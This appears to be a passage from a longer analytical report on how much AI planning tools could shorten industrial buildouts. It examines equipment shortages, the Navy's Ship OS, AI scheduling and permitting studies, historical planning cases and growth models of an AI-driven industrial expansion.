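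The queues to connect power plants to the grid show signs of improving. Projects that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Federal reforms took effect in most regions in 2024, but developers also withdrew over 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025, so it's hard to tell how much the reforms contributed. Shorter queues also don't remove the need for new power lines. The IEA says new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data centre.

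### Going round a shortage or jumping the queue

A developer that can't wait has several options, some of which increase the number of data centres the country can run, while others only change which developer's opens first.

Ordering early mostly moves a developer ahead in the queue. Turbine makers now sell reservations for future production slots, and whoever buys one pushes other buyers back. Early orders add capacity if they convince the manufacturer to expand. Utilities can also stock equipment before they know which customer will need it, which Kahrl and Frick list as a way to speed up connections. This moves the risk of a mistake to the buyer, as an early order does at the small plant in the first section.

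Standard designs do a little more for the country as a whole. When sites use identical transformers rather than slightly different ones, the owner of a delayed project can sell or lend its transformer to a project that is waiting for one. A factory that makes long runs of one model should also produce more with the same workers, as the wartime aircraft plants did.

Reusing a site adds usable capacity by bringing idle buildings and grid connections back into use. But the supply of such sites is limited, and developers take the best ones first.

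On-site generation adds power stations, but their turbines often come from the same factories that supply the grid. On-site plants also need more turbines to meet the same demand. A data centre's demand swings quickly and the site can't draw on other power stations during a breakdown, so the IEA calculates that a developer has to install 30–70% more capacity than the site uses. Twenty gigawatts of turbines can therefore support only 12 to 15 gigawatts of demand. Developers partly avoid the turbine queue by buying equipment designed for other uses. Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines, and another OpenAI partner ordered more than 670 piston engines for a site in Texas. These purchases add capacity until the suppliers of that equipment also have long waiting lists. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

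Flexible grid connections probably come closest to a gain with no drawbacks. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts, and existing customers use more than 800 for only 100 hours a year. A 200-megawatt data centre would normally have to wait for a bigger line. If it agrees to cut its demand during those 100 hours, it can connect immediately and run at full power 99% of the time. Kahrl and Frick describe versions in which the customer follows the grid operator's instructions or keeps to limits agreed in advance. The arrangement can be permanent or last only until the upgrade is complete. Regulators still have to decide who pays for the grid and who has authority over the connection. Kahrl and Frick think some of these changes will take longer than the one or two years that simpler reforms need.

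Some utilities also let customers build or pay for grid works themselves. This adds capacity but uses the same scarce transformers and electricians. As with xAI's substations, customers are mostly spending money to save time.

### When transformers are fixed in number

Suppose manufacturers can supply a country's data-centre developers with 120 large transformers a year, and each site needs four. Then 30 sites a year can open. If developers start 50 a year, the backlog grows by 20 sites a year and reaches 60 after three years. Those 60 sites would need two years' supply of transformers.

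| Change | Sites opened per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 30 |
| Every site finishes its building work six months sooner | 30 |
| One developer gets first claim on 40 transformers | 30, including 10 of its own |
| Developers release 24 transformers stored for sites that aren't ready | 36 in one year, then 30 again |
| Engineers leave out a spare, so that each site needs three | 40 |
| Transformer factories raise output by 9.4% | About 33 |

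In this example, perfect management on every building site would not speed up the buildout, because the buildings would only wait longer for their transformers. The favoured developer in the third row can truthfully advertise a record build time, but each of its 10 sites delays another developer's site.

Planning can still help elsewhere. Releasing the stored transformers is a one-time planning gain. Management consultants raised output by 9.4% in the Indian textile mills, and a similar improvement in transformer factories would let about three more sites open every year. Leaving out the spare differs from these gains because it would leave the sites with less protection against a breakdown.

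### How soon new factories will help

Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova, one of the largest, planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026. In October 2025 its chief executive saw no justification yet for expanding further, according to Utility Dive. GE Vernova's orders and reservations were then approaching 70 gigawatts, about three and a half years of production at the new rate. Mitsubishi, whose backlog grew from 23 to 32 gigawatts, aims to double its capacity.

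Transformer factories take a couple of years to expand. Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed to buy, has invested about $300 million in its American and Mexican plants. Its spending was due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). A new memory plant would probably take about as long. If it took 682 days, the average VerWey found for chip plants, a plant begun in early 2026 would start production around the end of 2027, the earliest the IEA expects the shortage to end.

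The turbine makers' caution may be reasonable. Cleanview reports that the main manufacturers lost money after a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they don't want to be left with empty factories again. A queue full of duplicate and speculative projects gives them little reason to trust the demand. During the Second World War, the American government got Alcoa to expand by taking on most of the risk. Technology companies could similarly sign long contracts that commit them to paying even if they no longer need the turbines. Better forecasts would also help, because a manufacturer that had known in 2022 what developers would want in 2026 could have opened the extra factories by now.

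## AI planning tools in shipyards, construction and permitting

Several companies now sell AI planning tools that they say will speed up industrial projects. Most of the gains reported so far are reductions in planners' hours rather than earlier opening dates. The most prominent example is the US Navy's Shipbuilding Operating System, or Ship OS, which uses software from the data company Palantir.

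### Ship OS and the 160 hours

In December 2025 the Navy announced that it would spend $448 million on Ship OS, starting with the yards and suppliers that build and repair submarines. The software combines data from the yards' and suppliers' separate computer systems to find bottlenecks. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), a pilot at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. Another pilot, at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, cut reviews of materials from weeks to under an hour.

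The 160 hours were probably staff time rather than elapsed time. TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher* (2025), a summary of an interview with a Palantir executive, describes them as a week's work for four full-time staff. If so, the yard gets each new schedule up to a week sooner and saves about 8,300 hours of planning a year. Submarine construction took nearly 29 million hours in 2026, so the saving is about 0.03% of the total. Any large gain would have to come from the yard following a better schedule.

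The Navy office that runs Ship OS hopes it will take months off submarine production, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain with AI*. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) describes a shared-savings contract, in which Palantir's pay depends partly on results. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the shipbuilding companies are meant to take over the running costs after two years. Whether they agree to pay will help show how much they value the software, though they might pay because it cuts their costs, even if it doesn't deliver submarines sooner.

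### Submarine delays since the announcement

Maintenance delays across the U.S. submarine fleet fell from 1,400 days in the 2024 fiscal year to 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026, according to Gossrow (2026) in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*. But two-thirds of that fall came before October 2025, when the Navy had not yet announced Ship OS and had at most piloted it. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who oversees the submarine programmes, credited three years of stocking spare parts, quicker approval of suppliers and simpler contracts.

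Every attack submarine under repair at Portsmouth, where the pilot took place, was on or ahead of schedule by November 2026, but so was every one at Pearl Harbor. The Navy had also reset some of the schedules after earlier delays. In one case it saved time by waiving the formal overhaul that normally follows a new submarine's first months at sea and having the work done at the pier instead of in a dry dock.

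Construction has improved less. The Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but the yards were building one a year in June 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. By October 2026 the rate was 1.1 to 1.2 a year, according to Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*. Over roughly the same period, construction hours rose from 22 million a year to nearly 29 million, so extra labour could easily account for the improvement. Submarines take years to build, so it is too early for Ship OS to have had much effect on deliveries.

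The first ten submarines of the current version have slipped by an average of almost three years since the Navy signed the contract. GAO attributes the delays to late deliveries from suppliers and a shortage of experienced workers. Software could warn a yard sooner that a part will be late, but the supplier would still have to make the part, and the initial rollout covers only about 100 of some 27,000 suppliers.

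The Defense Department has also put more than $10 billion into submarine yards and suppliers since 2018. Some of this spending shifts the worker shortage to other yards. Oakley (2026), in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, told Congress that a yard working for the Coast Guard lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby yard raised wages, which Navy officials said they had helped it do.

### A new plan for the *District of Columbia*

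The clearest recent attempt to speed up a submarine through planning did not use AI, as far as the Navy has said. The *District of Columbia*, the first of a new class of missile submarines, is at least 18 months late. Northrop Grumman was due to deliver the submarine's turbine generators by November 2021, and in 2024 the Navy secretary called their lateness one of the "most significant" causes of delay, according to Breaking Defense (2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the bow would be 13 months late, after the Newport News yard struggled with a complicated sequence of welds. The yard had to revise its plan and will use the new version on later submarines. To write that version at the start, a planner would have had to foresee a problem that the yard discovered while welding.

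In early 2025 the Navy and the shipbuilders decided to send all the large sections to Electric Boat's yard in Groton, Connecticut, by the end of the year. Breaking Defense's *Columbia-class submarines see construction ‘ramp up’, Navy official says* (2026) reports that the bow arrived in November 2025, seven months earlier than the yards had expected that January. It was still six months late by the original schedule.

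The early arrival exaggerates the progress because the sections weren't finished. GAO explains that workers at Groton still had to complete them, a job the original plan had assigned to other yards. Recorded build times for the Liberty ships were misleading for a similar reason.

The move may still save time, because Groton had workers with too little to do. The shipbuilder estimates that the submarine will be ready more than a year before the programme's official date of March 2029. If it is, much of the saving will be a planning gain, because the move matched existing work to idle workers. But crews may have to do jobs out of order inside a crowded hull, and Groton may lack the staff for testing. The programme won't change its official date until the yards show consistent improvement.

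This decision could matter far more than how fast a computer produces a schedule. An AI that detected the idle workers at Groton a year earlier would have been more valuable than one that saved four planners a week of work.

### When a faster plan brings an earlier finish

Suppose the small plant from the first section needs a detailed plan for installing its equipment, and planners take four weeks to write it. The equipment arrives in month 17, and the crew can't start without the plan. New software cuts the four weeks to an hour.

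| When planners can start | Delay with a four-week plan | Time the software saves |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the equipment arrives | None | None |
| Two weeks before | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| When the equipment arrives | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| When it arrives, and again after each of two design changes | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |

In the first row, the plan has five months of float, so writing it faster saves only the planners' wages. In the third row, the plan is on the critical path, perhaps because the supplier doesn't provide the final dimensions until delivery. In the last row, the crew stops work after each design change and waits for a new plan.

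The Portsmouth result may therefore be more important than the better-known one from Electric Boat. If a repair crew was waiting for a review of materials, cutting that review from weeks to an hour could return the submarine to sea weeks earlier. If the yard did its reviews while the submarine was still on patrol, faster reviews would not return it to sea any sooner. The Navy's announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

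### Reactors, generated schedules and cameras on site

Nuclear builders have started buying similar tools. In June 2025 The Nuclear Company, an American start-up that wants to build reactors in series, agreed to spend about $100 million over five years on a construction system developed with Palantir. The next month Westinghouse said it had used Google's AI to generate and improve work packages for building its AP1000 reactor. Even the fastest reactor described earlier took four years to build, so neither system could yet have been used on a reactor from first concrete to operation.

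AI planning software could recover some of the hours that nuclear crews lose waiting for materials and tools. But in the reactor cost model described earlier, higher productivity alone shortens construction only modestly, so the software would also have to reduce rework and late deliveries to save much more time.

For general construction, ALICE Technologies sells a program that generates many possible schedules from a model of the building and a list of crews, equipment and rules. The company advertises that the program shortens projects by an average of 17%. This vendor figure shouldn't be read as a gain from planning alone, because contractors can also use the program to test adding a second crane or a night shift, and any time saved that way comes from crashing (adding resources to finish sooner). A shorter schedule is also only a forecast until a contractor builds to it.

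Site-monitoring tools check what crews have done. Someone walks through the building with a camera, often on a hard hat, and software compares the images with the design. If a duct is in the wrong place, the contractor can move it before another crew closes the wall. That could prevent rework, but only if a supervisor would otherwise have missed the mistake. Buildots, one of the vendors, found a link between uneven progress and late completion, but that doesn't show that monitoring makes projects faster.

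### Language models as schedulers

Published research on language models as construction schedulers has mostly tested them on written problems rather than real projects. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) gave models the certification exams that construction managers take, and noted that few studies had tested models directly on subjects such as scheduling. Passing such an exam is a reasonable first requirement, but the questions supply information that a manager on site would have to find.

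*CONSTRUCTA* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 4,340 activities from a real chip-plant construction schedule. Zhang and Yang hid some of the entries and asked the model to fill them in, then gave it more help in stages. The first score in the table is for an activity's start and finish dates, and the second is for details such as its floor, area and trade.

| Help given to the model | Dates correct | Other details correct |
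|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the schedule | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Definitions and textbook passages added | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Related activities added | 25.9% | 77.9% |
| Training on good and bad answers added | 37.3% | 82.2% |

General knowledge of construction hardly helped, but knowing which activities came before and after made a large difference. Even a more capable model would therefore need accurate data about the site. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably score much higher.

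Even a perfect score would not show that AI can shorten a project. The right answers were the dates human planners had already chosen, so a model scores well by reproducing their schedule, including any wasted time in it. Zhang and Yang also based each score on the model's top two predictions, which is generous for a schedule crews would have to follow.

*Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) gives the language model a more active role. Each time a simulated project reaches a decision, the simulator lists the activities that could start and the ways of doing each, and the model picks one, guided by scheduling rules that another program has evolved. This is closer to a site manager's job because the model has to respond as events unfold.

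The simulator makes planning easier in one way, because it always has a correct list of which activities are ready to start. On a real site, a foreman may not learn that a part is missing until the crew arrives to start the task. Different ways of doing a task can also use different amounts of labour or equipment, so a simulated project might finish sooner partly because it used more of them (crashing). None of these three studies measured how long a real project took.

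### Drafting and checking permits

Governments are trying AI on permits too. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs PermitAI for the US Department of Energy. The project has collected past environmental reviews in a searchable form and is developing tools to help officials draft new ones and sort public comments. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory began working with Microsoft on software that drafts the engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications. People then check the drafts. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California provided software from Archistar that checks building plans against local codes before the owner submits them.

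Software that speeds up drafting shortens only part of an environmental review. Suppose an environmental impact statement takes 26 months, about the American median in 2024, and writing takes 6 of them. Software that cuts the writing to one month would shorten the review by 5 months, or 19%. The other 20 months might go on field surveys, public comment and waiting for the developer to answer questions. A survey of nesting birds, for example, has to wait for the nesting season.

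AI may be more useful for checking a plan before submission than for drafting it. If an official would have returned the application after six weeks because of a missing measurement, finding the error on the first day would be a planning gain of six weeks plus the wait for a second review.

Errors could cancel out the time saved. American courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important problem or had no factual basis for its conclusion. A drafting tool that invented a reference, or copied a description from the wrong river, would give opponents an easy argument, and redoing part of a review could take longer than writing it by hand would have. Easier drafting might also bring in more speculative applications, like those that lengthen the queues for grid connections.

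### The case for constant replanning

Fast planning saves hours on each plan, but its main benefit may be that a project can have a new plan whenever something changes. Plans go out of date quickly and can take a lot of work to update, as DuPont found at Repauno, so many projects continue with a schedule that everyone knows is wrong.

Suppose a yard issues a new schedule every Monday, and on Tuesday morning a crew finds that its valves haven't arrived. The crew loses four working days if it waits for the next schedule, but only one if the yard issues a new schedule every night. If this happens once a month, daily replanning saves 3 of about 21 working days, or 14% of the crew's time. The real saving would be smaller, because a good foreman finds the crew other work in the meantime. But the foreman may not know that the substitute job will block another crew on Thursday. Software that tracks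 the whole yard might detect that conflict.

Fast replanning can also prevent rework. When an engineer moves a pipe in the design, the software could identify every crew about to build from the old drawing and stop them the same day.

Replanning too often can do harm. Crews prepare for a task by collecting tools, putting up scaffolding and agreeing who goes first, and some of that effort is wasted if the plan changes overnight. Constant changes would also undermine the weekly promises that the Last Planner System depends on. A good tool would therefore have to change only what the new information requires. Replanning also helps only if the crew has other work to move to, and a project held up by one missing turbine may not have any.

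Ship OS offers a chance to test all this because its suppliers are joining at different times. The Defense Post's *Keel Holdings, Palantir Deploy Data Platforms for US Navy AI-Driven Shipbuilding* describes one of the companies chosen for the first rollout. The Navy could compare how late parts arrive from early and later adopters, before and after each gets the software. Choosing the next suppliers by lottery would make the comparison much stronger, since the first companies may be the best organised. The Navy would also have to measure lateness against dates fixed in advance, or a supplier could improve its record by resetting its schedule.

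The yards would need to record idle hours and rework as well as delivery dates. If idle hours fell but submarines arrived no sooner, the software would have reduced their cost but not their build time. If idle hours and delivery times both improved at yards where staffing and equipment had hardly changed, that would be the first good evidence of a planning gain from AI. New capacity may soon make such comparisons harder. The defence company Anduril is putting $3.7 billion into what it calls a "software-defined shipyard" near Baltimore, and any speed it achieves will be partly due to the new site and machines.

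## How much of a buildout better planning could remove

The record of human planners is the best available guide to what AI planners could save, because no one has yet measured whether an AI planning tool helps a factory open or a ship be delivered sooner. That record suggests that better planning alone can shorten a project by roughly a tenth to a quarter. Projects that saved much more time also had more labour, better equipment, existing buildings or easier permits.

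### The cases side by side

| Case | Headline speedup | Measure | Part due to planning | What else changed | Evidence on planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US munitions, 1942–43 | 1.78 times the output in a year | Throughput | No visible effect from the Controlled Materials Plan, and at most 16% | New factories, more workers, bans on civilian production | Fairly strong (monthly data) |
| Liberty ships, 1942–43 | 241 days cut to 42 | Keel laying to delivery | Unknown | Finished yards, cranes, practice, work moved before the keel | Moderate |
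| German arms under Speer | 2.3 times the output per worker | Labour productivity | Little | Practice, equipment, a misleading base period | Moderate |
| Boeing's Seattle plant | 3.4 times the output per hour | Labour productivity | Up to 2.9 times, including practice | Equipment, large orders | Weak (one chosen plant) |
| DuPont shutdowns | 26% shorter | Duration | Up to 26% | Perhaps harder work | Moderate (no comparison group) |
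| Polaris missile | Three years early | Duration against the first schedule | Probably little | Emergency funding, a shorter-range missile | Weak |
| Lean car plants | 1.9 times the output per hour | Labour productivity | 1.2–1.4 times | Automation, car design | Moderate |
| Indian textile mills | 9.4% more output | Throughput | Nearly all | Very little | Strong (randomised) |
| California road contracts | 30–40% faster | Duration | Unknown | Extra spending | Good on the total, weak on planning |
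| Large dams | Delay was 27% of duration | Actual time against forecast | Probably under 27% | Optimistic forecasts, bad ground | Weak |
| American reactors | 72 months against 98 | Modelled duration | Under 27% | Skill, suppliers, regulation | Weak (a model) |
| Tesla in Shanghai | 18 months against 28 near Berlin | Agreement or announcement to first cars | Unknown | Permits, bank loans, practice | Weak |
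| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal | Under 10 months | Decision to first gas | Unknown | A chartered ship, a new law | Weak |
| Colossus | 122 days against 18–24 months | Duration | 5–7% of the saving, perhaps more | An existing building, gas turbines, lenient officials | Weak |
| Ship OS | 160 hours cut to 10 minutes | Planners' working time | No earlier submarine so far | Staffing, spare parts, contract reform | Too early |

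The largest figures that might be mostly due to organisation, such as Boeing's, measure hours of work rather than calendar time. Among the cases that measure calendar time, DuPont's shutdowns come closest to changing only the planning, and they took about a quarter less time. The only randomised trial in the table took place in mills that were already running.

The choice of cases also biases the table in both directions. Colossus and the Shanghai factory became famous because they were quick. Researchers study dams and reactors partly because they go badly, so these projects may have more waste to remove than an ordinary two-year factory project.

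### Three figures near a quarter

DuPont cut its shutdowns by 26%. Delay made up 27% of the average dam project's duration, and the gap between median and well-run reactors was also 27%. Similar numbers from such different projects might suggest that about a quarter of any project is waste that a good planner can remove.

The three figures compare different things. The DuPont figure compares the same job before and after a change in method. The dam figure compares each project with its own forecast, so more cautious forecasts would have reduced the figure without shortening construction. The reactor figure compares two modelled plants, and the better one also had more reliable suppliers and more productive workers.

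Nuclear power allows a rough test of whether delay against forecast measures the same thing as the gap between average and well-run projects. Delay against forecast averages 39% of the duration of nuclear projects, while the gap between average and well-run plants is 27%. This suggests the two measures differ, but the first figure covers projects worldwide and the second covers only American reactors.

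Each figure also depends on a choice that could have been made differently. Using the median dam instead of the mean gives 21%. DuPont's own forecast of a 78-hour shutdown would have meant a 38% cut, though part of that would have come from crashing. The figures therefore agree at 26–27% mostly by chance.

The figures are still useful as rough upper limits, because each one includes savings that planning alone could not have made. The dam figure is the least reliable, since a padded forecast can include wasted time. Narrower estimates are lower. Better scheduling shortened a simulated submarine overhaul by 7–9%, and better planning would save 13% if it explained half the reactor gap. Planning might therefore save a typical project between a tenth of its time, on a cautious assumption, and a quarter, on a generous one.

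### A limit for one reactor

If a planner removed all 26 excess months from the 98-month reactor project, the work would take 72 months and go 1.36 times as fast (98/72). No planner could speed it up more than that if the remaining 72 months are fixed.

| Share of the 26 months removed | Duration (months) | Speed compared with the median plant |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 91.5 | 1.07 times |
| Half | 85 | 1.15 times |
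| All | 72 | 1.36 times |

The condition matters because 72 months is only how long the cheapest group of American plants took in the 1980s. The Japanese reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took 48 months, about half as long as the median American plant. Practice and equipment explain some of that difference, but the comparison still shows that 1.36 limits only the speedup from catching up with well-run projects of the same kind.

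### A 48-month factory

A reactor is an unusual project, and the 98 months exclude the time before construction. A hypothetical factory might instead take 48 months from the decision to build to full output: 8 for design, 10 for permits, 24 for procurement and construction, and 6 for commissioning. In this first version of the example, each phase starts when the previous one ends.

Better planning cuts the last two phases by a quarter, from 30 months to 22.5. AI systems then do most of the engineers' work and cut design time by four-fifths, to 1.6 months. Finally, the government changes its rules so that permits take 2 months.

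| Change | Total (months) | Speed compared with the original | What saved the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 1.00 times | |
| A quarter off procurement, construction and commissioning | 40.5 | 1.19 times | Planning |
| Design cut from 8 months to 1.6 | 34.1 | 1.41 times | Automated labour |
| Permits cut from 10 months to 2 | 26.1 | 1.84 times | New rules |

The factory opens almost 22 months early, but planning accounts for only 7.5 of those months, about a third. A company that called the whole project "AI-planned" would overstate the time planning saved by a factor of nearly three.

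These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the total after each of the same three steps.

| Assumption | After planning | After faster design | After faster permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.5 | 34.1 | 26.1 |
| Planning saves a tenth of the last two phases | 45.0 | 38.6 | 30.6 |
| Planning saves two-fifths of them | 36.0 | 29.6 | 21.6 |
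| Twelve of the 24 months are a supplier's queue that the planner can't shorten | 43.5 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| Procurement and construction overlap with half of the permit period | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.1 |

Where the law allows it, overlapping the phases saves up to 5 months, more than raising the planning saving from a quarter to two-fifths does. When permits are quick, as in the last column, overlapping saves only one month.

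The four-fifths cut in design time is probably optimistic. Engineers often wait for soil tests or for the dimensions of a machine that the supplier hasn't finished designing, and faster drafting doesn't shorten those waits. If AI only halved the design phase, the factory would take 36.5 months after the first two steps instead of 34.1. But AI might also produce more complete drawings, and crews would then redo less work during construction.

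If procurement, construction and commissioning took no time at all, design and permits would still take 18 months, so better planning of the first three phases could build this factory at most 2.7 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would mean finishing the whole project in under five months, which is less time than commissioning alone originally took.

### More output from existing plants

Forecasts of very fast industrial growth often start instead from how much more existing factories could produce. Forethought's tenfold estimate, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is based on three gains multiplied together: the factor of three for better-run organisations, a factor of about two from AI instructions that make individual workers more productive, and another factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The exact product is 12.

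Davidson and Hadshar base the factor of three on productivity differences between firms. They use firms two standard deviations above the average, which were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average in three studies. They stop at two standard deviations because AI without advanced robots would do less to improve a firm's equipment.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* uses similar data and reaches a much smaller figure. It compares the average American plant with one at the 90th percentile, which gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of that gap, the share that management, research, computing and workers' education account for. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and errors in the data. Closing a third of the gap would raise the average plant's output by about 12–14%.

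Forethought and Binder disagree mostly because Forethought compares average firms with a more exceptional group and assumes AI can close the whole gap, while Binder assumes it can close a third. Binder's assumption has better support, because it uses a study that measured how much of the gap each factor could explain. It could still be too low if AI managers turn out better than the best human ones. But the third also includes research and education, so planning alone would close less of the gap.

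Neither figure measures how long it takes to build a new plant. Tripling a factory's output by reorganising it doesn't shorten the time it took to build. Davidson and Hadshar recognise this in a footnote. They multiply the gains from better workers and better firms to get a sixfold increase in output, but Forethought allows only a factor of two to four when estimating how quickly the number of robots and factories could double, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

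They apply that factor to the time American manufacturing would need to reproduce its capital. The sector's buildings and equipment are worth about twice the value it adds each year, so producing an equal amount of new capital would take about two years. Dividing by two to four gives 6 to 12 months. Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time as a small further correction because very ambitious factories can go up in under a year. This seems too confident, since factories built that quickly usually had other advantages too.

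Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious about faster growth. In theory, a robot could earn back its cost in about five months, but doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories within weeks, which they call a fiftyfold speedup. They expect this to be very expensive and think it would probably need significant technological progress.

Higher output does shorten buildouts by clearing the queues for equipment faster. GE Vernova's turbine backlog was about three and a half years of production. The company would clear it in 14 months if it tripled its output, and in just over three years with 13% more output. In the 48-month factory with a 12-month supplier's queue, tripling the supplier's output would save 8 months, slightly more than all the planning on the site would save. The supplier would also need three times as many castings and other parts, so every firm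 in the chain would have to improve by a similar amount.

### Growth with construction delays

Binder's main estimates don't rely on better planning. They start from input-output tables, government statistics that show what each industry buys from the others. By combining these with data on each industry's buildings and machines, an economist can calculate how fast the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and every industry reinvested its output. For the United States in 2017, the system would double roughly every year. Binder explains that this is much faster than today's growth mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Extra factories would be of little use without enough workers to run them.

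The estimate is therefore about automated labour and saving. If people still consumed half the output, the doubling time would rise to 20 months.

Construction delays enter the calculation because a machine can't help to make other machines until someone has installed it. Suppose the economy would grow at a continuous rate *k* if new capacity worked immediately, but each new piece of capacity takes *D* years to start working. The growth rate *g* then has to satisfy

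*g* = *k* × e^(−*gD*)

The last term is less than 1 because the capacity opening today came from orders placed *D* years ago, when the economy was smaller. With *k* set at 0.69, which means a doubling every 12 months without delays, the equation gives these results:

| Average delay (months) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 17.2 |
| 12 | 18.7 |
| 18 | 21.5 |
| 24 | 24.0 |

If better planning cuts a 24-month delay by a quarter, the economy doubles every 21.5 months instead of every 24. This shortens the doubling time by about 10%, or by only about 8% if the delay starts at 12 months. The gain adds up over several doublings, but even a large improvement in planning would matter less than whether robots can do the work.

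The same table also shows that build times alone would not delay the effects of AI by decades. In this simple model, a two-year delay slows growth a lot, but the economy still doubles every two years. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a common sceptical view that factory build times and regulation could stretch the effects over decades. Regulation might still do so, as might a failure to automate the work.

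Binder's faster scenarios assume far more than good scheduling. They assume no regulatory or administrative time, the fastest construction times anyone has demonstrated, and robot crews that work around the clock. They also count the time needed to make equipment but leave out the queue for it, so a power transformer takes three months. This is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its transformer factories, but customers now wait two years or more.

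Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if machines are cheaper and shorter-lived, no offices are needed for human staff, and production uses older methods that need less equipment. Better management shortens the doubling time only modestly, because part of its benefit is saving labour, which would already be cheap.

The path from today's economy to that one would be slower. Binder calculates that if AI able to do all human work arrived at once, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would bid up machinery prices and construction wages, so the shortages that delay data centres today would probably spread to other industries.

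In Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder dismisses a few years of delay in adopting the technology as a rounding error, because nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense for a forecast of the whole century, but a few years makes a large difference to how soon a particular factory could open. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

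### Converting car factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, compares the growth of a robot economy to how the United States converted its factories in the Second World War. In one version, an AI company starts buying car factories in February 2028. The country makes about a million cars a month, so at one robot per car, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The company expects to produce a million robots of various kinds a month by the middle of the year. At the same rate, that would require every car factory in the country, although many robots would be smaller and simpler than a car.

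In a footnote, the forecasters put the conversion at about five times the historical speed, which they consider a reasonable but very uncertain guess for a million superintelligent managers. American munitions growth sped up in January 1942 and stopped 23 months later, in December 1943. A fifth of that is just under five months, which fits the dates in the story. At 1.36 times the historical speed, the conversion would take 17 months.

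Planners would have to cut 80% of a buildout's original duration to make it five times faster. The war record gives little reason to think they could, because much of the delay was the time needed to build and equip plants. But the story doesn't rely on planning alone. The company is worth $10 trillion, has government backing, and operates in special economic zones that free it from the usual red tape. AI systems have also designed robots that are better and cheaper to make. Some of the fivefold speedup therefore comes from money, government support, lighter regulation and new technology, but the footnote doesn't give the share from each.

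The forecasters also cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built Colossus, one of the world's largest data centres, in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt". Musk said it took 122 days, which is 17–22% of the time other builders had quoted, or close to a fivefold speedup. But xAI achieved this mainly by finding an empty factory and running its own turbines. Car factories also come with buildings and power, so converting them is faster than building on open land, but only until the AI company has bought all the suitable ones.

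### A planner better than any human

The main objection to using this record is that all the planners in it were human. A superhuman planner might find a sequence that no project manager would think of, or redesign the product, the process and the supply chain so that most of the old tasks were no longer needed. The record might then be as poor a guide to its speed as horse breeding was to the speed of cars. One reader of Forethought's essay objected that even its estimates underrate superintelligence, and the person who replied acknowledged that those estimates assume AI no better than top humans.

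As the objection says, the record of past buildouts doesn't set a physical limit on speed. Some steps in construction can't go faster without new materials, but the waits are usually short. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure in Binder's model, and an advanced chip takes about three months to pass through its factory. These waits don't explain why a reactor takes 98 months.

The objection is weaker when it concerns planning alone. *AI 2027* imagines AI systems watching through workers' phones, telling them which part to install where, and calling every supplier at the same time. Those would be planning gains, because the workers and equipment stay the same and only the information improves. The reactor formula gives a rough estimate of the time saved. It treats 30% of the well-run plant's 72 months as depending on the hours of work and 70% as fixed. If perfect instructions doubled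 productivity, the plant would take 61 months. With infinitely productive crews, it would still take about 50, which is 1.9 times as fast as the median plant. The formula comes from a model of projects that needed extra labour, so it may be far off at this extreme. A planner might also shorten some of the fixed 70%, for instance by starting tasks earlier.

Wartime factories are better evidence for the objection. Boeing's managers took years to develop a layout that made each hour of work far more productive. An AI that could work out the final layout on the first day would give a new factory years of learning at once, with much the same equipment. This could be the largest gain available to a superhuman planner. It would help most with products made in large numbers, such as ships and aircraft, and less with a single plant on an unfamiliar site.

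But Boeing's managers learned partly by watching what went wrong, and some of that information didn't exist beforehand. A superhuman planner could order better surveys of a site and simulate the work, but surveys take time, and a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it uses. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* leaves open whether people would know which robots and machines to build once AI could do all cognitive work.

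A superhuman planner would also run into shortages. Once it had used any spare transformers, the number of new sites would again depend on how many transformers the factories made.

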